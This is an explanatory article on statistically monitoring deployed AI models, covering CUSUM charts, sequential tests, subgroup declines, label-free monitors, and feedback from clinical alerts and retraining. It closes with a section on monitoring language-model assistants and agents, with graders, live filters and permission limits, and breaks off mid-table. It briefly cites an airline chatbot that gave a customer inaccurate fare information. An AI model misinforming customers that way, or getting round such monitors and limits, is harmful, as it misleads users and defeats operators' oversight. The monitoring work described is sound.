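*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the weights for outcomes that are either right or wrong. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability at the bad error rate and its probability at the good one. If the bad rate is 15 per cent and the good rate is 10 per cent, an error adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, and a correct case adds ln(0.85/0.90), or −0.057. About seven correct cases therefore cancel one error.

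| Case | Result | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.057 | 0 (reset from −0.057) |
| 2 | Error | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Correct | −0.057 | 0.348 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.057 | 0.291 |
| 5 | Error | +0.405 | 0.697 |

While accuracy is 90 per cent, the average weight is 0.1 × 0.405 − 0.9 × 0.057, or −0.011, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 85 per cent, the average is +0.012 and the total climbs. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, identifies this change of direction as the basic property these methods rely on.

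The reset stops good past performance from hiding a recent decline. *Debate*, an exchange about how to monitor surgeons, makes this point. Without the reset, 1,000 cases at 90 per cent accuracy would leave the total at about −11. If accuracy then fell to 85 per cent, the total would take about 890 more cases to climb back to zero.

The hospital must also choose the threshold at which the chart raises an alarm. Statisticians judge a threshold by the average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm, which should be long when the system is working properly and short when it is not. For the X-ray model, a threshold of 4 gives one false alarm in roughly 5,000 cases and detects the fall to 85 per cent after about 260 cases on average. Testing batches of 250 at the 5 per cent level gives false alarms about as often, but takes at least 310 cases on average to detect the fall, and longer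 if accuracy drops in the middle of a batch. The chart's advantage is greatest when accuracy falls sharply. If it falls to 50 per cent, the chart raises an alarm after about two dozen cases.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only modestly. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. For the X-ray model, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds about 80 cases to the delay.

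Some real declines will still go unnoticed. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, used CUSUM charts in 48 simulated runs with an artificial shift. Doubling the alarm threshold cut the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3, but it also cut the number of detected shifts from 41 to 38 and raised the average detection delay from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise choosing a method according to how much harm false alarms and late detection would do. A lower threshold makes sense when late detection could mean a missed cancer and a false alarm would only waste an engineer's afternoon.

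An operator can also set the threshold by simulation, as Hubig and colleagues recommend. The operator simulates many runs of a healthy system, each as long as the planned monitoring period, and records the highest total in each. The threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of the runs exceed, or another percentage if the operator prefers a different false-alarm rate. Hubig and colleagues tried this for Bavarian hospitals and found that detection depended heavily on the number of patients. For small hospitals, with seven relevant patients a year, most charts failed to detect a real deterioration within the year. A clinic that uses an AI tool on a handful of patients has the same problem whatever threshold it chooses, and would have to pool its results with those of other clinics.

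The simple chart also assumes that all cases are equally hard. If the hospital starts receiving more difficult X-rays, errors will rise even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of image. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in monitoring surgeons by giving each patient an expected risk. A complication in a high-risk patient then adds less to the total than one in a low-risk patient.

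### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each check, so running many checks produces frequent false alarms. Suppose a hospital group tests 10 variables at each of five sites every day. Even if nothing has changed, these 50 checks will produce an average of 50 × 0.05, or 2.5, false alarms a day, which is about 75 a month. The staff who investigate them will probably stop taking alarms seriously well before the month is over. If the checks are independent, only about one day in 13 will pass without a false alarm. If some are related, such as those on age and on years in work, the average is still 2.5 a day, but the alarms arrive in clusters.

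The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks. With 50 checks, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the checks together will produce a false alarm on no more than one day in 20. But the correction makes each check less sensitive, so the X-ray test above needs about 600 labelled cases instead of 250. An operator can often do better by dropping checks whose results would not change what anyone does.

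*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often common tests raise alarms when nothing has changed. The experiment, repeated five times, drew 30 daily batches at random from a public dataset of census records with 14 variables, so every alarm was false. One of the tests was the stability index, with 10 bins and a limit of 0.2.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
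|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

This is a small simulation on one dataset, but theory predicts similar results for small batches. Potgieter and colleagues found that with 50 cases, a single unchanged variable exceeds even the more lenient limit of 0.25 almost a quarter of the time. With 14 independent variables, at least one would exceed it on about 98 per cent of days.

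The results for the other tests are harder to interpret. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are the same with and without it, so the experiment doesn't support this. The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level should raise an alarm on about half of all days, yet the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did so on fewer than one day in 30. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction.

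Singh also shifted one variable, age, by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest shifts on up to 90 per cent of days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing. Changing only one of 14 variables favours tests that examine each variable separately, so MMD may still be useful for other changes. But the result shows that a test can raise few alarms because it is insensitive, so a low false-alarm count means little until someone has checked that the test can detect a change that matters.

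### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Checking a system repeatedly with an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely, because the test is valid only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance. A team that checks its dashboard every morning and acts on the first significant result has many chances to mistake random variation for a real change. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that use one language model to grade another, ran a standard test over a moving window of results on data with no change. The test eventually raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. A sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, did so in about 3 per cent.

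Many sequential tests work like a bet. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply the idea to a deployed model's error rate. An imaginary gambler starts with one euro and bets, case by case, that the error rate is above a tolerated level, *ε*. After each case the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*z* − *ε*)

where *z* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. If the true error rate is *ε* or lower, the game is fair or unfavourable, and no strategy can be expected to make money. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the error rate is too high.

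The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 euros for an *α* of 5 per cent. The probability that this ever happens to a healthy system is at most *α*, a result known as Ville's inequality. Suppose many gamblers each start with one euro, play a fair game and stop on reaching 20 euros. Because the game is fair, the average wealth of the whole group stays at one euro, so at most one in 20 of them can reach 20 euros. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the formal version. The limit holds however often anyone looks, so the team can check every morning or after every case.

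With *ε* = 0.10 and *λ* = 5/9 for the X-ray model, each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and each correct case multiplies it by 0.944. The natural logarithms of these multipliers, 0.405 and −0.057, are the CUSUM weights. If accuracy is 85 per cent from the start, wealth reaches 20 euros after roughly 250 cases on average.

A CUSUM chart resets to zero after good results, so it will eventually raise a false alarm even if the system stays healthy. The betting test never resets, which keeps its chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5 per cent, but the gambler loses almost all the money during a long healthy period. After 1,000 cases at 90 per cent accuracy, the gambler typically has about 0.00002 euros left, and a later decline takes a long time to detect. One solution is to divide the original euro among many gamblers who start on different dates, so that some still have enough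 to bet with when performance declines. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring loan-risk models, describes PITMonitor, a tool that combines bets in this way and also estimates when the change occurred.

The guarantee of Timans and colleagues covers one test over time, not many tests in parallel. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points to a solution, which is to average the gamblers' wealth and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20 euros. This is valid even if the tests are related. However, if only one of 50 tests has found a real problem, that gambler must win about 1,000 euros to lift the average to 20, which is the same threshold that the Bonferroni correction would set.

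Real data can also break the assumptions behind the guarantee. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through sequential detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. Switching detectors did not help, because the problem was the assumptions about the data. For example, forecast errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so a bad week can look like overwhelming evidence of a problem. The paper recommends that anyone who claims such a guarantee also run the actual software on data known to be clean and report how many alarms it raises, which is good advice for any monitor.

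An alarm may correctly signal a change that does no harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes sequential methods that respond only to shifts that reduce performance.

### Declines that the average hides

A system could pass every test so far and still fail some of the people it serves. Suppose the X-ray model handles 10,000 cases a month, including 1,000 from a clinic with an older scanner.

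| | Cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hospital | 9,000 | 90% | 91% |
| Clinic with older scanner | 1,000 | 90% | 81% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 90% | 90% |

The error rate at the clinic has almost doubled, from 10 to 19 per cent, but a small improvement elsewhere exactly offsets the increase, so no test of the overall error rate can detect it, whatever the sample size. The same can happen with predictions. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two shifts among a bank's customers, one that raises predicted risk and one that lowers it, which together leave the average unchanged. An analyst who watches only the average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

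The operator therefore has to test important groups separately, with enough labelled cases from each. Detecting a fall from 90 to 81 per cent with the error rates used above takes about 84 cases. A random sample of 250 from all X-rays would contain only about 25 from the clinic. The hospital would have to label about 840 to get 84, so sampling the clinic directly takes far less labelling. The operator can also keep a CUSUM chart for each group. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses such charts to track a model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, and to study what happens when the mix of patients shifts towards a group that the model serves less well.

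Testing more groups produces more false alarms. Testing 20 groups at the 5 per cent level gives an average of one false alarm per round. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests reduces this risk, but the clinic then needs about 170 labelled cases instead of 84. The operator should therefore decide in advance which groups matter most, because of the law, the severity of the possible harm or a known weakness such as an old scanner.

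Monitoring a list of patient groups can miss a decline in a group that nobody thought to include. To find such groups, Dolin and colleagues suggest marking each prediction as right or wrong and testing whether the joint distribution of patients' characteristics and these marks has changed. This test can detect a decline among, say, women over 70 with a particular implant, even if overall accuracy is stable. It will also respond if the hospital starts seeing more of these women and the model reads their X-rays as well as before, so an alarm does not prove that the model has got worse.

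Another approach is to search for the group, above a minimum size, whose accuracy has fallen the most. Dolin and colleagues list this as an open problem. Among thousands of possible groups, some will appear to have declined by chance, and the search will pick those out. An operator that finds such a group should label new cases from it that were not used in the search, then repeat the performance test on them.

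## Judging performance when outcomes are missing or altered by the system

The performance tests above need true outcomes, which many operators receive late or not at all. If a bank's model for two-year loans starts to fail in March 2026, a test on completed loans may not reveal the fault until March 2028, and the bank meanwhile keeps lending based on faulty predictions. Rare outcomes also delay testing, since a ward with one death a week needs almost a year to record 50.

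The bank can watch for an earlier sign, such as payments missed in the first six months. This shortens the wait, but it overlooks borrowers who pay on time until they lose their jobs, and the link between early missed payments and eventual default may change. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge a model using few true outcomes or none.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

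Many models give a probability that each answer is correct. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right in 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 80 per cent. The average confidence of a calibrated model is therefore an estimate of its accuracy that can be calculated without knowing any outcomes.

Suppose a loan model is 95 per cent confident in its answers for 600 of 1,000 applicants and 75 per cent confident for the other 400. Its estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 75, or 87 per cent. If the lower-confidence group later makes up 600 of every 1,000 applicants, the estimate falls to 83 per cent. The bank can calculate this on the day they apply.

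The method fails under concept drift. In a recession, borrowers of every kind may default more often even though their applications look the same. The model returns the same probabilities, so the estimate stays at 87 per cent even if the real accuracy changes.

Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A model trained mostly on salaried staff may be 95 per cent confident in its predictions about freelancers and get many of them wrong. Some label-free methods offer a guarantee against false alarms, but these guarantees rest on assumptions about calibration that are difficult to validate, according to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The direct way to check calibration is to collect the missing outcomes.

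### D3M: comparing models that fit the old data equally well

Two credit models can agree about salaried staff but disagree about freelancers because the training data included too few freelancers to determine which model is right. Disagreement between plausible models is therefore a sign that the data have shifted toward cases where the deployed model may be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build a monitor called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

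1. **Train.** Developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each possible answer, instead of a single score. The average gives the model's official answer, and random draws from the range give alternative answers.
2. **Calibrate.** A computer takes a batch of familiar inputs that the developers kept out of training. It draws many alternative sets of answers, works out the share of inputs on which each set differs from the official answers, and records the largest share. Repeating this with many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
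3. **Deploy.** The computer does the same with a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is in the top *α* of the normal range, such as the top 10 per cent.

The last step needs neither outcomes nor the original training data, so it suits a hospital that may not keep old patient records on the machine that runs the monitor.

Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version that searches every model that fits the old data well enough. If a shift is harmless, the false-alarm rate exceeds *α* by at most a small amount that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If a shift is harmful and raises the largest possible disagreement, the monitor will probably detect it given enough inputs. The practical version only samples these models, so the guarantees apply to it only approximately.

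Both results assume that the right answer for any given input has not changed, so D3M would also fail in the recession. The deployed model must also be good to begin with. If it is poor, the plausible alternatives may already disagree more about familiar inputs than about new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of detecting a harmful shift is then little higher than the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the operator collects.

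The table gives the share of runs in which D3M detected a known drop in a model's performance on three public datasets, at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The figures in brackets are for Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during use.

| Dataset | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38% (24%) | 25% (57%) | 69% (82%) |
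| Everyday photographs, new collection | 40% (37%) | 45% (54%) | 74% (83%) |
| Lymph-node slides, new hospitals | 89% (97%) | 93% (100%) | 99% (96%) |

D3M comes close to Detectron on the images while needing much less. On the heart data, its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points, which may be why it did worse with 20 inputs than with 10. A test that checks only for changes in the inputs detected 98 per cent of the drops on the heart data with 50 inputs, but it will also respond to harmless changes.

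Nguyen and colleagues also tried D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018. Its performance barely declined in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added patients from other age groups, performance clearly fell, and D3M and every rival method detected the drop. Neither experiment isolated a change in the relation between input and outcome, which is the change that matters most to a bank in a recession.

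### Combining a few true outcomes with many guesses

Even a small number of true outcomes makes the problem much easier. The prediction-powered risk monitoring of Zhang and colleagues uses a small labelled sample, a larger unlabelled one and a second model that guesses the missing answers. The second model can be a language model or even the deployed model itself. The estimated error rate is

*η* × *G* + (*T* − *η* × *g*)

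where *G* is the error rate on the unlabelled cases according to the guesses, and *T* and *g* are the error rates on the labelled cases according to the true answers and the guesses. The number *η* sets how much the estimate relies on guesses.

Suppose radiologists label 100 random X-rays from this month and a second model predicts the labels for 1,000 more. The deployed model's answers differ from these predictions on 12 per cent of the 1,000. On the 100 labelled X-rays, its answers differ from the radiologists' labels 16 times but from the second model's predictions only 11 times. The predictions therefore understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, and with *η* = 1 the corrected estimate is 17 per cent.

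The 100 labels alone would give an estimate of 16 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the 11 errors that the guesses reveal are all among the true 16, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points. Achieving that using labels alone would take more than twice as many. Poor guesses would add noise, so the method lowers *η* when the guesses have matched the true answers badly in earlier rounds.

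The method averages the error rate over all rounds since launch. It calculates a lower limit for this average, which stays valid however often anyone checks it, and an upper limit for the baseline error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerated amount. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses.

This guarantee covers every kind of change, including concept drift, and holds no matter how bad the guesses are, because the true answers correct them. But it requires freshly labelled random cases in every round. The method therefore works for X-rays, which a radiologist can label today for a fee, but not for two-year loans, whose outcomes won't be known until 2028.

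In tests with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per round, the gains were modest. An image classifier's error rate crossed the tolerated level at round 600. The new method raised an alarm at about round 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the labelled cases. A label-free method raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering exam questions, the error rate crossed the level at round 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about round 500, compared with 530 for the labelled-only method. With better guesses from GPT-4.1, the alarm came at round 450 on average, compared with 509 with guesses from a small open model. Zhang and colleagues ran most of these tests with a lenient false-alarm limit of 25 per cent, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

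Much of the delay comes from averaging errors over the whole period since launch. If a system has an error rate of 10 per cent for 1,000 rounds and 20 per cent after that, the average takes another 250 rounds to rise by two percentage points, even for someone who can see every outcome. A long good record hides a recent decline, as it does on a CUSUM chart without the reset.

### When a useful alert looks worse

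The outcomes discussed so far were missing but unaffected by the system. Many systems, however, are meant to change outcomes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hospital patients would deteriorate under ordinary care, and an alert flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital records if staff ignore the alert, and what it records if they act on it and prevent half of those 80 deteriorations.

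| | Staff ignore the alert | Staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Apparent precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients who were flagged) | 80% | 67% |

Both of the alert's scores fall when it helps staff prevent 40 deteriorations, and both would be zero if staff prevented all 80 that it flagged. With 40 prevented, the recorded error rate, which counts false alarms and missed patients, rises from 14 to 18 per cent, so the betting test described earlier could raise an alarm about a system that is working as intended. Timans and colleagues, who designed that test, acknowledge more generally that a shift in the data can be a sign of success.

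The hospital cannot recognise this success from its scores. Its records would be the same if only 60 patients had been going to deteriorate and the alert had flagged 40 of them but helped nobody.

A system can also prevent outcomes from being recorded. If a bank's model rejects freelancers who would have repaid, the bank never finds out, and its records on approved loans may still look excellent. To detect such errors, banks can lend to a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

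The opposite error, in which a harmful system's scores improve, is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

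In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of the fast group survive. AUC is a common score for such models. It is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more patients die, as the model predicted.

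Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in the AUC means harm. For an alert that directs a new treatment to high-risk patients, a fall in the AUC means the alert is helping patients and a rise means it is harming them. In the radiotherapy case, where everyone used to receive treatment and only patients with a good outlook still do, a rise means harm. These rules assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic, an old policy of treating everybody or nobody, and an unchanged mix of patients. Few hospitals meet these conditions, so the rules are more useful as a warning of possible harm than as a definitive test for it.

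Their second result is that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, using it either changed no treatment or changed only treatments that made no difference. A hospital that requires calibration to stay stable would therefore reject every alert that helps patients. In the ward example, patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent now deteriorate only 20 per cent of the time because the alert works, so the model is no longer calibrated.

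### How retraining can damage the model

When a model's scores fall, the usual response is to retrain it on recent data, but this can remove alerts that were preventing harm. Suppose the ward's alert goes off whenever the predicted risk exceeds 30 per cent. In the recent records, only 20 per cent of patients with the flagged pattern deteriorated, because staff stepped in. A model retrained on these records predicts a risk of about 20 per cent for such patients and stops flagging them. Staff then no longer step in, and the 40 deteriorations they had been preventing occur again.

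Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. In one experiment they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death and simulated its use in the next period. To represent lives saved, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a share of the patients the model had correctly flagged. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

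Even when the alert saved only 5 per cent of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Vaid and colleagues (2023) held sensitivity at 90 per cent, so the decline mainly took the form of more false alarms. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model leaves unflagged, fell from 44 to 27 per cent. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, across the study's results, one retraining cut specificity by 9 to 39 per cent of its original value.

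One model can also distort another's data. Of the 1,074 deaths in one training set, 404 followed acute kidney injury, so an alert that prevents kidney injury also prevents some deaths. A mortality model trained on the resulting records had 8 to 15 per cent lower specificity. Two models running at once interfere more directly, because treating a patient in response to one model's alert changes the measurements used for the other's prediction. When staff acted on 75 per cent of correct alerts, the share of kidney predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45 to 33 per cent.

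These results come from a simulation, and prevention may not explain all of the loss, because Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for up to 1 per cent of patients correctly classed as low risk. This represented neglect by staff who trust the model too much. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds instead of collapsing. They accept that a model also decays if nobody updates it, so the lesson is to find out which outcomes the model has altered before retraining on them.

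### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. The software still calculates every score, but staff do not see the alert for, say, one flagged patient in ten. If 40 per cent of these patients deteriorate, compared with 20 per cent of those whose alerts staff saw, the hospital learns that the alert is still accurate and that it halves the risk. Outcomes for the patients whose alerts were withheld can also be used for retraining, because the alerts did not affect them.

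With the error rates used for the X-ray test, distinguishing a 40 per cent deterioration rate from a 20 per cent rate requires withholding about 40 alerts, which the ward reaches after 2,000 patients. About 16 of those 40 patients deteriorate instead of 8, so withholding the alerts leads to roughly eight deteriorations that staff could have prevented.

When alerts are withheld for some patients, staff who have learned from other alerts which signs to look for may treat those patients better too, which hides part of the benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers. They prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after launch, because other changes in care may happen at the same time. But such a trial needs more patients than one that randomises them individually, because patients of the same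 doctor or ward tend to resemble one another. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, adds that a randomised trial typically takes at least a year, by which time the hospital may be using a newer model.

Silent running means calculating scores for every patient without showing them to anyone. It is the cleanest way to measure accuracy before launch because the model cannot affect the outcomes. However, patients during that period miss any benefit the alerts would have brought, and the hospital cannot learn how staff will respond to them. Silent running is less useful after launch, because when a hospital tests a new version silently beside the old one, staff are still acting on the old version's alerts, which can affect the outcomes.

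An easier option is to record interventions. The hospital logs who saw each alert, what they did and when, so that analysts can later identify patients whose outcomes the model may have altered. Vaid and colleagues tried two ways of using such records in retraining, and neither fully restored performance. Adding intervention status as an input made the new model rely too heavily on it, and excluding patients who had received an intervention removes many of the most informative cases. Without records of who acted on which alerts, the hospital may have to exclude every flagged patient, which in the ward example would leave only 20 of the 100 patients at risk. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports the researchers' advice that health systems promptly start tracking affected patients.

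With good records, analysts can also try causal adjustment, which estimates what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose the 200 flagged patients consist of 100 severe and 100 mild cases, and that staff treated 80 of the severe cases but only 20 of the mild ones. Among the untreated, 12 of 20 severe patients deteriorated (60 per cent), as did 16 of 80 mild ones (20 per cent). The raw rate for untreated patients, 28 of 100, is too low because most of them were mild cases. Since the flagged patients were half severe and half mild, analysts weight the two rates equally, which gives the alert an estimated precision of 40 per cent.

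The adjustment works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If nurses also treated patients because they looked grey, and nobody recorded this, the estimate will be wrong and no one will be able to detect the error from the data. The adjustment also fails if staff treat every severe patient, because there are then no untreated severe patients for comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest building models from the start that predict the outcome under each treatment. This avoids confusing patients who are at low risk with those who are at low risk because they are treated, but it requires similar assumptions.

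### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

Withholding alerts is morally troubling because the people who could act on a computer's warning about a patient never see it. That patient bears the risk, perhaps without having agreed to it, while later patients benefit.

One reply is that the objectors assume the alert helps, which nobody knows until someone has made the comparison. The alert may lead to needless antibiotics or draw nurses away from sicker patients. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is the usual justification for randomised trials of drugs. Patients in the withheld group still receive the care that everyone received before the alert existed. Failing to make the comparison can also harm patients, because a hospital that tracks only precision might switch off the ward's alert, which prevents 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

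This reply is convincing for a new alert but less so once a comparison has shown a clear benefit. If a hospital has already found that an alert halves the risk, it can hardly claim to be uncertain about the benefit, so continuing to withhold alerts at random indefinitely is hard to defend as routine monitoring. The hospital can reduce the harm by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, and by deciding in advance when to stop. If it cannot install an alert everywhere at once, it can introduce it to wards in random order and compare them with the wards still waiting.

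The effect of an alert can sometimes be measured without deliberately withholding it. If the threshold is 30 per cent, patients with a predicted risk of 29 per cent receive no alert, while very similar patients at 31 per cent do. Comparing the two groups shows whether the alert helps patients near the threshold, but not whether it helps those at highest risk. A sensible compromise is to randomise alerts at launch and after major updates, when their benefit is uncertain, and to rely on recorded interventions in between.

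### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known dispute about a deployed medical model concerns the sepsis alert sold by Epic, an American maker of electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their main results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a precision of 12 per cent. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the alert would have caught 33 and raised about 240 false alarms.

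Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC after launch can also mean that a model is helping, and say that this changes how we might read results such as Wong's. They are right in principle, but prevention alone is unlikely to explain numbers this poor. By the arithmetic of the ward example, an alert with a true sensitivity of 80 per cent would appear to have 33 per cent only if staff prevented 88 per cent of the flagged cases.

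Results varied widely in later tests of the same version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies of five of Epic's models and found lower and more variable performance than the company had reported.

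Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second is trained on each hospital's data and uses the current international definition of sepsis. The second version ranks patients much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But precision was still low, staff still received many alerts, and performance varied widely between institutions. The study therefore recommends that each hospital validate the model locally.

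Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also exposes the new version to the feedback that Vaid and colleagues simulated. A hospital that used the first version for years would train the second on records in which some patients avoided sepsis because of an alert. If the hospital did not record which alerts staff acted on, it has no reliable way to identify those patients.

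## Monitoring language models and AI agents

A hospital can eventually check a sepsis alert against what happened to the patient. Such a check is seldom possible for language models and agents, because they produce open-ended text or actions with no single right answer. Suppose a travel company runs a website assistant built on another company's language model, and a customer asks whether she can change her flight after a death in the family. Many different replies would help her, but a fluent, sympathetic one may still state the wrong rule. Pan and colleagues cite a real case of this kind, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

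The travel company therefore has to define an error before it can count any. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* says that much work on AI safety assumes people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. That assumption is little help to someone writing instructions for a monitor. Pan and colleagues propose a stricter standard than whether the final answer is correct. They count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. By this standard, an assistant that correctly guesses the refund rule without looking it up has failed, because its next guess may be wrong.

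People also use language models for more tasks than anyone can test. Teachers plan lessons with the same model that programmers use to write code, so a single average score may not show how well the model works for either group. The travel company's customers will ask about visas and vaccinations whether or not the company planned for it.

Outputs vary between runs, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If the assistant answers a question correctly nine times in ten, it has only a 59 per cent chance of answering correctly five times in a row. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several attempts. For agents, the chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in a task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 82 per cent of the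 time.

Finally, the supplier may change the model, or the software and servers around it, without changing the model's name. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the old evidence may no longer hold, so someone has to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

### A working set-up

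The travel company can start with a fixed set of test questions and send them to the live service every night through the same route that customers use. Since the questions stay the same, a change in the score can't come from a change in what customers ask. Detecting a fall from 90 to 87 per cent takes about 670 answers by the formula used for the X-ray model, for example 134 questions asked five times each. Fewer are enough if the assistant reliably passes most questions and reliably fails the rest, because the score then varies less from night to night. The company should keep the questions private so they don't end up in a model's training data, and add new ones when customers find new uses.

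Fixed questions cannot reveal a problem that nobody thought of, so the company also needs to grade a random sample of real conversations. An automated grader, usually another language model, assesses each one against written criteria, such as whether the reply matches the fare rules, and people check part of its work. Customers' reactions can also reveal problems. For example, a customer who writes "that isn't what I asked" has flagged a likely error. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose unknown failures from the way users respond. This method will tend to miss errors that users do not notice, such as a false refund rule that a customer believes.

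Neither method stops a harmful reply from going out. For that, the company needs live filters that can block a request or a reply. To limit delay and cost, operators often run a small classifier on every message and send only the suspicious ones to a larger model. They must also accept that filters will block some harmless messages. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of a million harmless messages a month, it blocks 5,000 of them, perhaps including a traveller's question about which medicines are illegal in Japan.

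Agents need closer control because a bad action may be impossible to undo. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's while giving it as little authority as untrusted software. Permissions and checks outside the model should limit what the agent may do, so that it cannot waive those limits. If the travel company lets its assistant change bookings and pay refunds, it might use the following (invented) rules.

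| Action | Check before the action |
|---|---|
| Look up a booking | Software confirms that the customer has logged in |
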